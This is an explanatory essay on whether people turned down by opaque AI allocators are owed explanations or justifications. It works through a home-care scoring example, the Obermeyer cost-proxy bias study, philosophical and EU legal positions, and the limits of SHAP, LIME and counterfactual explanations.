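# Explanation and justification for AI systems that allocate by opaque learned objectives

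## Background: kinds of reasons and objectives learned from data

Hospitals, banks, employers and governments use AI systems to help decide who gets scarce goods such as medical care, loans, job interviews and welfare payments. An allocator is a system that makes these decisions, or whose ranking the staff follow in practice. Someone an allocator turns down can ask for an explanation of how or why the decision came about. They can also ask for a justification, which is an account of why the decision, or the rule behind it, is right or at least acceptable. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about which of these the people running the system owe. They disagree most when the system has learned from data what to favour and nobody can tell what that is by inspecting it.

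### Two questions about one refusal

Suppose a hospital runs a home-care programme with room for only a few of its patients. An allocator scores every patient on two inputs, last year's medical spending and the number of chronic conditions, and the places go to the highest scores. Say the rule is

score = 0.8 × spending (in thousands of dollars) + 0.5 × chronic conditions

and the last place goes to someone with a score of 6. Ana has five chronic conditions, and her care cost $3,000 last year. Her score is 2.4 + 2.5 = 4.9, so she misses out. Ben has two conditions and cost $9,000. His score is 7.2 + 1.0 = 8.2, and he gets a place.

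Ana was refused because her spending was too low to lift her over the threshold. That fully explains how she was refused, and she can check it with a calculator. It doesn't settle whether refusing her was right, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the programme is for. Ana is sicker than Ben by the only direct measure of illness in the data. If the programme exists to help the sickest patients, low spending is a strange reason to refuse her, since it may only mean that she lives far from a clinic or can't take time off work. If the programme exists to cut the hospital's bills, the hospital has at least the start of a defence.

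A person can also have a justification without an explanation. Suppose the hospital replaces the formula with a model that nobody can follow, and a panel of doctors then examines the patients and finds that everyone who got a place was sicker than Ana. Ana now has a decent justification, but she still doesn't know how the model arrived at her score.

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, and they find that European law provides for explanation more clearly than for justification. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but it contains no explicit requirement to justify them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the language of accountability, which is close to justification, but does not explicitly require justification.

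### Operative and normative reasons

Ana asks for reasons in both of her questions, but "reason" can mean two things. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it motivated anyone. An operative reason is a consideration that actually drove the decision. When a person makes the decision, philosophers usually call this a motivating reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference between a normative reason and a person's own reason for acting with a Chancellor, the minister in charge of taxes, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be the Chancellor's own reason. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The normative reason would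 still exist, but it would not be her reason for acting.

The Chancellor might then defend the tax in parliament by talking about child obesity. Everything she says could be true, and the country would get a tax that the evidence supports. Some people would think that only the Chancellor is at fault and that the tax is fine. Others would think that she has wronged the citizens by giving them a reason that wasn't hers, however good it was. Much of the argument about AI allocators is about which of these reactions applies to them.

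These terms need some care when applied to machines. On an influential account of human action, a person who acts for a reason sees something that counts in favor of the act. Ana's scoring rule shows no sign of doing this. Spending and conditions are its operative reasons only in the weaker sense that, at those weights, they determined the order of the list.

### How a system acquires an objective

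In machine learning, numbers like the 0.8 and the 0.5 are learned from data rather than picked by a committee. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, lays out the steps using an imaginary job applicant, Nora, whom a hiring algorithm rejects. The same steps lead to Ana's refusal.

Developers first collect training data: past patients, each with a set of inputs x (spending, conditions) and a label y, the outcome that the system is to predict. They then choose a type of function f with adjustable weights w, and a loss function L, which measures how bad each wrong guess is. A computer adjusts the weights, usually in many small steps, to make the total loss over all the past patients as small as it can:

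choose w to minimise Σ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training produces a learned function. When Ana applies, the hospital represents her as a new set of inputs, which leaves out anything about her that nobody measured. The function returns a score, and the hospital acts on it.

Kasirzadeh stresses that a different choice at any of these stages, whether in the data, the learning method or the way the system represents the applicant, could have produced a different outcome. Most technical work on explanation deals with the later stages and shows which features of the applicant the function responded to. Kasirzadeh objects that this gives Nora no reason to trust the prediction.

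The learned objective is what the trained function actually favours. People specified the label and the loss, but the weights of 0.8 and 0.5, which make $1,000 of past spending count as much as 1.6 chronic conditions, were the ones that best fitted the data on past patients. With two inputs and a linear formula, anyone who sees the weights can work out this exchange rate and object to it. But when thousands of inputs interact, the rate can differ from one patient to the next, and no line of code states it. The learned objective may also have little to do with the hospital's announced goal, such as finding the patients who need the most care. One can try to recover the objective by observing the system's choices, though there are proofs about how far this can succeed.

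### Secrecy, complexity and inscrutability

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to decision. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) traces opacity to three sources.

The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy. Northpointe owns COMPAS, a tool that informs decisions about pre-trial detention in the United States, and does not disclose how it works. Ana's formula is simple, but it would be just as opaque to her if the hospital had bought it from a company that kept it secret.

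Complexity can also make a system opaque. In Lazar's example, a social media platform combines human moderators, ranking algorithms, interface design and huge amounts of behavioural data, and no one person understands the whole. A hospital's system might combine an insurer's billing codes, a vendor's model, the hospital's own cut-off and a doctor's referral, any of which could be why Ana lost her place.

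The last source is inscrutability, which comes from learning itself. Large models weigh relations among up to trillions of variables in some cases, and these relations need not be smooth. Increasing an input may raise a score up to a point and then suddenly lower it. According to the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, even developers often have difficulty predicting how and why general-purpose models behave as they do.

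Different sources of opacity need different remedies. A court can order a company to publish its formula, and careful documentation can make a chain of systems understandable. But Ana would understand little more than before if every weight of a large neural network were published.

### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

Something close to Ana's case happened in the United States. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that health systems and insurers used to pick patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year. At the academic hospital in the study, the system automatically identified patients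 above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers had data that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, its training target, its scores and the patients' later health records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital used that prediction as if it measured the need for care.

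To look for bias, the team compared patients with the same score. Writing R for the score and Y for what later happened, a score is unbiased in this sense if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

so that at any given score the two groups go on to have the same average outcome. With cost as the outcome, the algorithm more or less passed: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. With health as the outcome, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings pointed the same way. The explanation is that the health system spends less on Black patients who are just as ill, by $1,801 a year on average at the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understates how sick they are.

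The paper contains two estimates of how much difference a better target would make, and its abstract reports only the larger. That estimate comes from a simulation in which the team replaced healthier white patients above the 97th-percentile line with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual illness counts, which nobody has at the time of the forecast. For the smaller estimate, the team trained new models that differed only in their target and tested them on patients who were not in the training data.

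| What the new model predicted | Black patients' share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share. This increase was much smaller than the one in the simulated swap, but it is probably a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random within each band of scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

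If a patient had asked this hospital how the system had passed her over, it could have truthfully answered that the system forecast low costs for her. The forecast was reasonable, and a list of the inputs would have raised no alarm about race. The mistake was inferring need from cost, which is a failure of justification. That inference was not absurd, because the programme existed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. The case is also easier than some, because the target was on record and Obermeyer and colleagues could test others. When a system's learned objective differs from the target it was trained on, no recorded label identifies that objective.

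### Public reason

Even if everyone knew exactly what an allocator favoured, they might disagree about whether it should. Political philosophers address this kind of disagreement with the idea of public reason, which requires political power to rest on reasons that citizens with different values could reasonably accept. John Rawls, its best-known advocate, began from what he called reasonable pluralism, the tendency of people who reason freely to go on disagreeing about fundamental values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the broader principle formally: a coercive law L is publicly justified if and only if each member i of the public has sufficient reason Rᵢ to endorse it. Theorists dispute whether everyone must share the same reason, and some add that people must sincerely hold the reasons they offer. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns,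 2017) applies the idea to algorithms. A bank might defend refusing a loan by citing the track record of its machine-learning methods or, more fancifully, divine providence, and the applicant might accept neither. So a bank can give reasons and explanations without justifying its decision to the applicant. Accountability would be a formality if the bank's standards always prevailed, but letting the applicant's always prevail would allow anyone to veto even the most accurate and careful system. Binns argues that the operator must account for the system in factual and moral terms that all reasonable people could accept.

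The scope of this requirement is disputed. Rawls applied it only to constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice, which would probably leave out one hospital's home-care list. Other versions that Binns describes cover private bodies and decision-making power in general. The dispute matters less as an allocator's reach grows. Someone refused by one lender can try another, but nobody can opt out of a system that sets the terms for a whole country. Software already concentrates power in this way. Lazar points out that the head of Northpointe could affect bail decisions across dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. In the most extreme case, an AI would steer an entire economy, trading growth against equality and present consumption against future consumption on everyone's behalf. These choices are basic questions of justice even on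 Rawls's narrow reading. If such a system had learned its objective, its operators might be unable to state the trade-offs they were asking citizens to accept.

### Four views of what Ana can demand

Lazar argues that those in charge of systems that govern people owe an explanation of how a decision came about, so that the community can tell whether they are using their power legitimately. A rival view is that a sound justification is enough, whatever produced the decision. Others hold that the reasons the hospital gives for refusing Ana must be the ones that actually led to the refusal. Some would instead ask the hospital to justify the whole system, rather than this one refusal, by its goals, its rules and how it distributes benefits and burdens.

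## The view that people are owed an explanation of how the decision was made

On this view, whoever runs an allocator must be able to explain how it reaches its decisions, even when the decisions are good. Defenders disagree about who should receive the explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe it to the person they refuse, who needs it to look after her own interests. Lazar argues that they owe it mainly to the political community that allows them to hold power. Neither asks for a record of every calculation inside the model.

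### Looking after one's own interests

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) begins with people who cannot find out why something happened to them. In Kafka's *The Trial*, officials arrest Josef K., put him through a process whose rules he never learns, and execute him without telling him the charge. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model called IMPACT to identify its weakest teachers. The city fired some teachers partly because of their scores, and they could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had worked with them, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

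Vredenburgh argues that these people lack "informed self-advocacy", the ability to tell decision-makers what matters to them, plan their conduct around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. Vredenburgh uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights to argue that this interest grounds a right. On this account, rights need a strong defence because they limit what decision-makers may do. The interest must be weighty, widespread and under threat, the right must protect it better than the alternatives would, and nobody could reasonably reject the burden the right imposes.

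The interest matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and that give some members authority over others. If Ana could easily get home care elsewhere, she would have less need to understand one hospital's rules. Since she can't, she should at least be able to follow the rules and correct errors. Vredenburgh compares this with punishment, which most people think is legitimate only if the person punished had a chance to obey the law.

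Without an explanation, people may not recognize evidence that they were wronged. This is a reply to the objection that they need only such evidence, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, was able to file a discrimination complaint using little more than this tip. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known that they had a case. Without the employer's reasons, someone who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer was treating the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one.

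Vredenburgh argues that people need different explanations for different purposes. To plan, they need the rules and general causal knowledge, such as what tends to make borrowers repay. To have a say and hold others to account, they need a "normative explanation", which states the rule and the main reasons for it. Ana would learn from this that the hospital ranks patients by past spending because it takes spending to indicate need, and she could reply that her own spending doesn't reflect her need.

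This already includes part of a justification, but Vredenburgh requires less than public reason does. The hospital must state its reasons for the rule, but they need not be ones that every citizen should find acceptable. A hospital can therefore meet the duty by stating a bad reason, which Ana can then challenge.

Vredenburgh doesn't usually require an explanation to include the motives behind a particular decision, because the general rule is often enough to expose a mistake. An Australian government system known as Robodebt looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over fortnights. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. The system would assign her $500 in every fortnight and conclude that she had claimed too much. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge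 their debt notices without knowing more about how the system had handled their own files.

The hardest problem for Vredenburgh's case is cost. An explanation simple enough for everyone to follow may be too crude to be useful, while a detailed one may help only people who can hire an expert. Writing a personal explanation for each applicant would cost institutions too much. Vredenburgh proposes giving everyone a high-level description of the rules and free access to experts, who would do what caseworkers do in welfare offices. When Indiana automated its welfare system, a state senator complained that people who received a "failure to cooperate" notice no longer had anyone to call to find out which form or signature was missing. An adviser who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could, such as many people being treated the way Kyle Behm was.

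For a neural network, the high-level description may come from a simpler model that imitates the complex one. Vredenburgh concedes that such a description may be somewhat inaccurate and could give people an illusion of understanding. When the stakes are high and a system distributes harms or entitlements, the right therefore rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply. The standard is looser for benefits that people compete for, where it may be enough that all applicants understand the rules equally well. Home care could be an entitlement or a competitive benefit, and Ana's claim is much weaker if it is a competitive benefit.

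### Being able to tell that power is legitimate

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Barring some overwhelming need, power is permissible only if those who hold it use it legitimately and have the authority to use it.
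2. They meet these conditions only if the community can tell that they do.
3. The community can tell only if the powerful can explain their decisions.
4. So the powerful must be able to explain their decisions, including the computer systems behind them.

The first step rests on freedom and equality. Power threatens both even when a wise person holds it, so good results are not enough to justify it. Legitimacy, in Lazar's sense, concerns how people use power. They must stay within limits, apply known rules consistently and answer to those who challenge them. Authority concerns who may use power, and Lazar traces it to authorisation by the people subject to that power, usually through democratic processes.

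The argument depends mostly on its second step. Part of the support for that step is practical, since nobody can enforce limits on conduct that they can't observe. But Lazar also thinks that people's ability to tell how officials treat them is part of what makes power legitimate. Equality is a relationship, and relationships depend partly on how the people in them understand them. On his view, people who cannot tell whether officials treat them as equals do not have equal standing.

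Lazar makes a similar point about authority with an imaginary town that appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter that someone else dropped. The passer-by can't tell the constable from a stranger pretending to be one. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

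In the third step, "explain" covers both causal and normative explanation. A causal explanation might identify, for example, which engineers, vendors and officials contributed to an outcome. A normative explanation, in Lazar's sense, cites the agent's beliefs and intentions and the reasons she acted on or would offer in justification. Vredenburgh uses "normative explanation" more narrowly, for reasons that count in favour of a rule. For a computer system, Lazar wants to know which rules it applies, what data it learned from and which features drive its outputs. He also wants to know whether a slight change in the data, or an arbitrary choice between equally accurate models, would have reversed the result. The hospital would have to show that illness itself drives the score, rather than something correlated with it.

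For Lazar, an explanation should reveal whether the right considerations drove a decision. What he calls a mere justification can show that the powerful used their power well, but not that they followed proper procedures or had any right to decide. People may also need an explanation most when the decision was wrong and no justification exists. Lazar compares a community that relies on a model nobody understands to someone who runs her life by horoscope and happens to do well. She is less in control of her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

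Ana herself may get little from this. Lazar asks for explanations that are available on request and that a reasonably competent citizen could use, but an explanation of the whole system may be enough. When publicity would defeat the system's purpose, as with military AI, the explanation can go to elected representatives in a secure setting.

This last concession raises a doubt about the third step. If citizens can rely on representatives who have seen an explanation in private, perhaps they can also rely on inspectors who have only tested the system's results. Lazar answers a related objection about medicine. Patients sensibly take treatments that nobody can explain, because trials have measured the effects and because patients have good reason to trust doctors, whose interests match their own. Lazar replies that governments and companies that predict people's behaviour often can't offer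 such evidence or grounds for trust, and sometimes there is no correct answer against which to check the prediction. This reply is strong for a system that predicts who will reoffend but weaker for a home-care list, since Obermeyer and colleagues could check the scores against patients' later health.

### Accurate systems and the people who use them

Other philosophers think good results are enough. Alex London, for instance, argues that insisting on explanations in medicine can harm patients if it leads doctors to choose less accurate tools. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, tries to answer them while also judging by results. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision using the system's output, so an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions.

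Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those who saw the output of a system that was right 86% of the time were right only 53.9% of the time, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. People can also trust a system too much. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate assistant spent less time on the task and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

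Although these results show that accuracy isn't enough, they don't establish that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that feature attributions and counterfactual explanations have made little or no difference to how well people use AI advice. People who saw them also got no better at predicting what the system would do, and Buijsman infers that the methods failed to explain anything. That inference is reasonable, but it leaves the case for better explanations dependent on a few studies, including some in which researchers designed explanations to make the system's answers easier to check.

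The argument from correcting mistakes is stronger. Someone may agree with every fact in her file and still object to how the system combined them, but she can't make that objection without knowing how it did so. Developers can also fix an error more easily when they know what caused it. These arguments are about results. Buijsman also presents procedural arguments from Vredenburgh, Lazar and others that people should be able to influence decisions about their lives even if the outcomes would be the same.

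Still, Buijsman does not want to ban opaque systems. If one leads to better decisions despite these problems, the argument from results favours using it. Buijsman proposes giving such systems tasks that let people explain the final decision without referring to the system. One health insurer, for example, lets software approve claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. Anyone whose claim is rejected can then get an explanation from a person.

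This works for insurance because paying one customer doesn't use up another's money. Ana's hospital has a fixed number of places, so if software admits Ben automatically, his place is gone before any doctor opens Ana's file. A full explanation of her refusal would then have to include why the software admitted Ben instead. Another of Buijsman's examples, a system that suggests which tests to run on patients who may have sepsis, is a better model for the hospital. The software could suggest tests that show how ill each patient is, and doctors could then rank the patients by the results.

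### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, which helps in interpreting the articles but isn't itself an article, so lawyers disagreed about whether a right to explanation existed.

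The Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled that dispute. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. Yet the information it gave her indicated that her credit was very good.

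An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, saying the agency had already told her enough. She went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought she should get the formula, the data about her that went into it and the value it assigned her on each factor. To let her check this, the expert also wanted her to see other scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

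The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. They also said the agency must explain how it arrived at the assessment it actually used, rather than the more favourable one it had shown her. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

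The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation of some other calculation. But they don't give CK an easy way to check the explanation she receives, and she may have to rely on a judge to do it.

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further by covering decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, as well as fully automated ones. It applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and access to essential public services. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

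It is less clear when people can use this right. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and postponed only certain obligations and types of system, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. Article 86 is among the Act's remedies, outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so read literally it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that set the legal framework for these systems have been postponed, until 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until then, a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk for the purposes of Article 86.

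Tajouri and colleagues note that neither law defines "explanation" or explicitly requires a justification. As a result, the agency in CK's case might well satisfy Article 15 by truthfully telling her that her age and address had lowered her score, without defending its use of either.

### Reasons that an opaque system may not have

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that people have good motives for wanting explanations. They want to check that decisions are fair, keep some control over their lives and spot harm to society. But Taylor doubts that opaque systems can satisfy these motives.

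A natural way to explain a decision is to identify a factor without which it would have gone the other way. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her mortgage because she had no long-term loan history. But loan history might show how responsibly people borrow, or it might only correlate with wealth, in which case the rule seems less fair and could entrench inequality. Taylor argues that the applicant needs to know why loan history counts to tell which is the case.

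It may be impossible to identify even the factors that made a difference to a complex system's decision. Finding its reasons is harder still, because a system has no motivations to report. Taylor compares asking for them to asking a cloud why it rained. The company behind the system may have reasons but often keeps them secret. Taylor adds that a right to explanation would subject banks and other institutions to far more scrutiny than their human managers faced, so the case for it would have to be very strong. Taylor would rather judge systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object without knowing why it does.

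Vredenburgh and Lazar can both reply. The reasons for using loan history are the bank's, and a regulator can make the bank disclose them. Lazar notes that officials can say what rules they followed, what evidence they used and who authorised the decision without analysing anyone's private motives. On the burden, Vredenburgh points out that administrative, employment and credit law already require institutions to give reasons.

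These replies work best when a person chose the factor. Suppose the bank trained a model to predict who would default, and training determined how much weight loan history received. The bank can explain why it wanted to predict defaults, but it may not know whether loan history is useful because it reflects responsible borrowing or because it reflects wealth. Researchers could investigate that, so some of what Taylor asks for is difficult but not impossible to find out. But a learned objective can also contain trade-offs that nobody chose or can recover, and there may be no reasons behind them that the bank could disclose.

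Defenders of the duty can accept this and conclude that the bank shouldn't use the model. The right Vredenburgh defends rules out some opaque systems. Lazar writes of cases where the community can't determine whether power is legitimate: "If it is not possible, then you already have your answer." Taylor's objection doesn't refute the duty by itself, because a bank that can't explain one model can often use another. But the replacement may be less accurate. If a hospital switches to a cruder rule that it can explain, some sicker patients may lose their places to healthier ones, and defenders of the duty have to say why those patients should be worse off.

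Judging outcomes has limits too. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias this way, without explaining any one patient's score. But judging outcomes gives people little help in challenging individual decisions, as Buijsman points out about information on whole systems. A hospital could pass every audit of its outcomes and still have refused Ana because a clerk left two of her conditions off her record.

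## What feature attributions and counterfactual explanations tell the person affected

Ana needs an account of her own case to find out that a clerk left conditions off her record. If the hospital uses a neural network, nobody can get that account by reading the network's weights. Operators of such systems often run a separate program after the decision to produce what is called a post-hoc explanation. Some of these programs produce feature attributions, which divide the model's output into shares credited to each input. Others produce counterfactual explanations, which state a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Either kind can be accurate, but how much Ana learns depends on choices made in producing the explanation, which it usually leaves out.

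### Dividing a score into shares

The best-known feature attributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates them with a shared taxi. If Alice calls the car, it costs $10, and picking up Bob adds another $10. If Bob calls it, it costs $15, and picking up Alice adds $5. The total is $20 either way. Each passenger's share is the average of what they add in the two orders, which is $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob.

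Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to machine learning in a method called SHAP. The inputs replace the passengers, and the score replaces the fare. Let v(S) be the score one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the set S. With n features in all, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

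where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds to what S already gives. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose the hospital replaces its formula with a neural network that gives Ben a score of 0.8. The expected score is 0.2 when no features are known, 0.5 when only his spending is known and 0.3 when only his conditions are known.

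| Order | Spending adds | Conditions add |
|---|---|---|
| Spending first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Conditions first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Spending gets 0.4 and conditions get 0.2, which with the starting 0.2 make 0.8. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values add up in this way, give zero to a missing feature, and never lower a feature's share when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

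Ben learns that his spending raised his score twice as much as his illnesses did, but not whether spending should count at all. As with the old formula, the numbers don't depend on what the programme is for. They would be the same if the input were Ben's race instead of his spending, provided the model responded to it the same way. The method credits each input with the amount it adds to the score on average, which doesn't show whether the hospital treats patients fairly.

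Still, the shares can help someone begin to question a score. If the formula is linear, like the hospital's old one, and the inputs are unrelated, each input's share is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. If the average patient costs $5,000 and has three conditions, the average score is 5.5. Ana's spending then contributes 0.8 × (3 − 5) = −1.6 and her conditions contribute 0.5 × (5 − 3) = +1.0, so her score is 4.9. She can see that low spending counted against her, and she can ask the hospital why it should.

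SHAP also needs a rule for estimating the score when a feature is unknown, and different rules can give different explanations of the same score. Suppose a model scores patients only by their spending, at 0.1 for every $1,000. The model also receives each patient's distance from the clinic but ignores it. Half the patients live far away and spend $2,000 on average, while the other half live nearby and spend $8,000 on average, so the average score is 0.5. Ana lives far away and spends $3,000, so she scores 0.3.

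If the program fills in unknown spending from patients who live as far away as Ana does, the expected score given her distance is 0.2. Averaged over both orders, the attributions are −0.15 for distance and −0.05 for spending. If the program instead fills in spending from all patients, they are 0 for distance and −0.2 for spending. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values the first way and offer the second as a simplification that makes them easier to estimate.

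Neither calculation contains a mistake. But Ana would conclude from one that she lost mostly because of where she lives, although moving next door to the clinic would not change her score unless her spending also changed. She would not learn from the other that her distance from the clinic might be why her spending is low. She can't tell from a bare list of shares which calculation the hospital used.

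### A straight line near one patient

LIME takes a different approach, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) set out in *Why Should I Trust You?* It makes many altered copies of a patient's record, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

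Here f is the model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the patient, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features in the formula. The result is usually a short linear formula whose coefficients serve as the explanation.

Two people can get opposite explanations from the same model in this way. Suppose the score rises with spending up to $6,000 and then falls, perhaps because many of the costliest patients in the training data moved into nursing homes and stopped costing the hospital anything. A line fitted around Ana's $3,000 slopes upwards, so she is told that higher spending would have helped. A line fitted around a patient who cost $10,000 slopes downwards, so he is told that lower spending would have helped. Both lines are accurate where they were fitted, but as Babic and colleagues note, a straight line that touches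 a curve at one point can't follow it everywhere.

The same person can get different explanations, because someone has to choose the size of the neighbourhood. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, fitted lines at the same point on a curve over different ranges, and some lines rose while others fell. The altered copies are also a sample, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

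Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model curves sharply even near the patient's case, no straight line may match it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the line fits and showing people the result. Ana should get that figure with her explanation, because she can't tell a good fit from a bad one without it. The figure wouldn't settle which method to believe, though. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings do not reproduce Shapley values, so a hospital that ran both methods on Ana's file could get two different lists of reasons.

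### What would have changed the answer

Counterfactual explanations tell a person what would have changed the decision, without describing the model. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and would have approved it if she had earned £45,000. The Court of Justice similarly suggested telling CK how far different data would have changed her result.

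The calculation is training in reverse. In training, a computer keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Here it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the person's data x until it finds a new version x′ that gets the desired score y′:

minimise λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the computer keeps raising λ until the result is close enough. The second term, d, measures how far x′ is from the person's real data. Wachter and colleagues suggest

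d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a typical distance between a patient's value for feature k and the median. A change of $1,000 therefore counts as small if spending varies a lot between patients. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which makes them easier to understand.

Under the hospital's original formula, Ana scored 4.9 and needed more than 6. Her five conditions gave her 2.5 points, so she needed just over 3.5 from spending, or bills of just over $4,375. At her actual spending of $3,000, she would have needed eight conditions. If the typical deviations are $2,000 and one condition, the change in spending has a distance of about 0.7 and the change in conditions a distance of 3. The program would pick the change in spending and report that she would have been admitted if her spending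 had been $1,400 higher.

That sentence is true, but it doesn't justify the decision. It describes a patient exactly as ill as Ana who gets the place because her bills are higher. If the hospital wants to help the sickest patients, this is closer to evidence against its rule. Patients assessed by the system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have received sentences just like it. The sentence is also bad advice, because it effectively tells Ana to run up medical bills. Since the number of places is fixed, the threshold would rise if enough rejected patients followed that advice, and $1,400 would no longer be enough.

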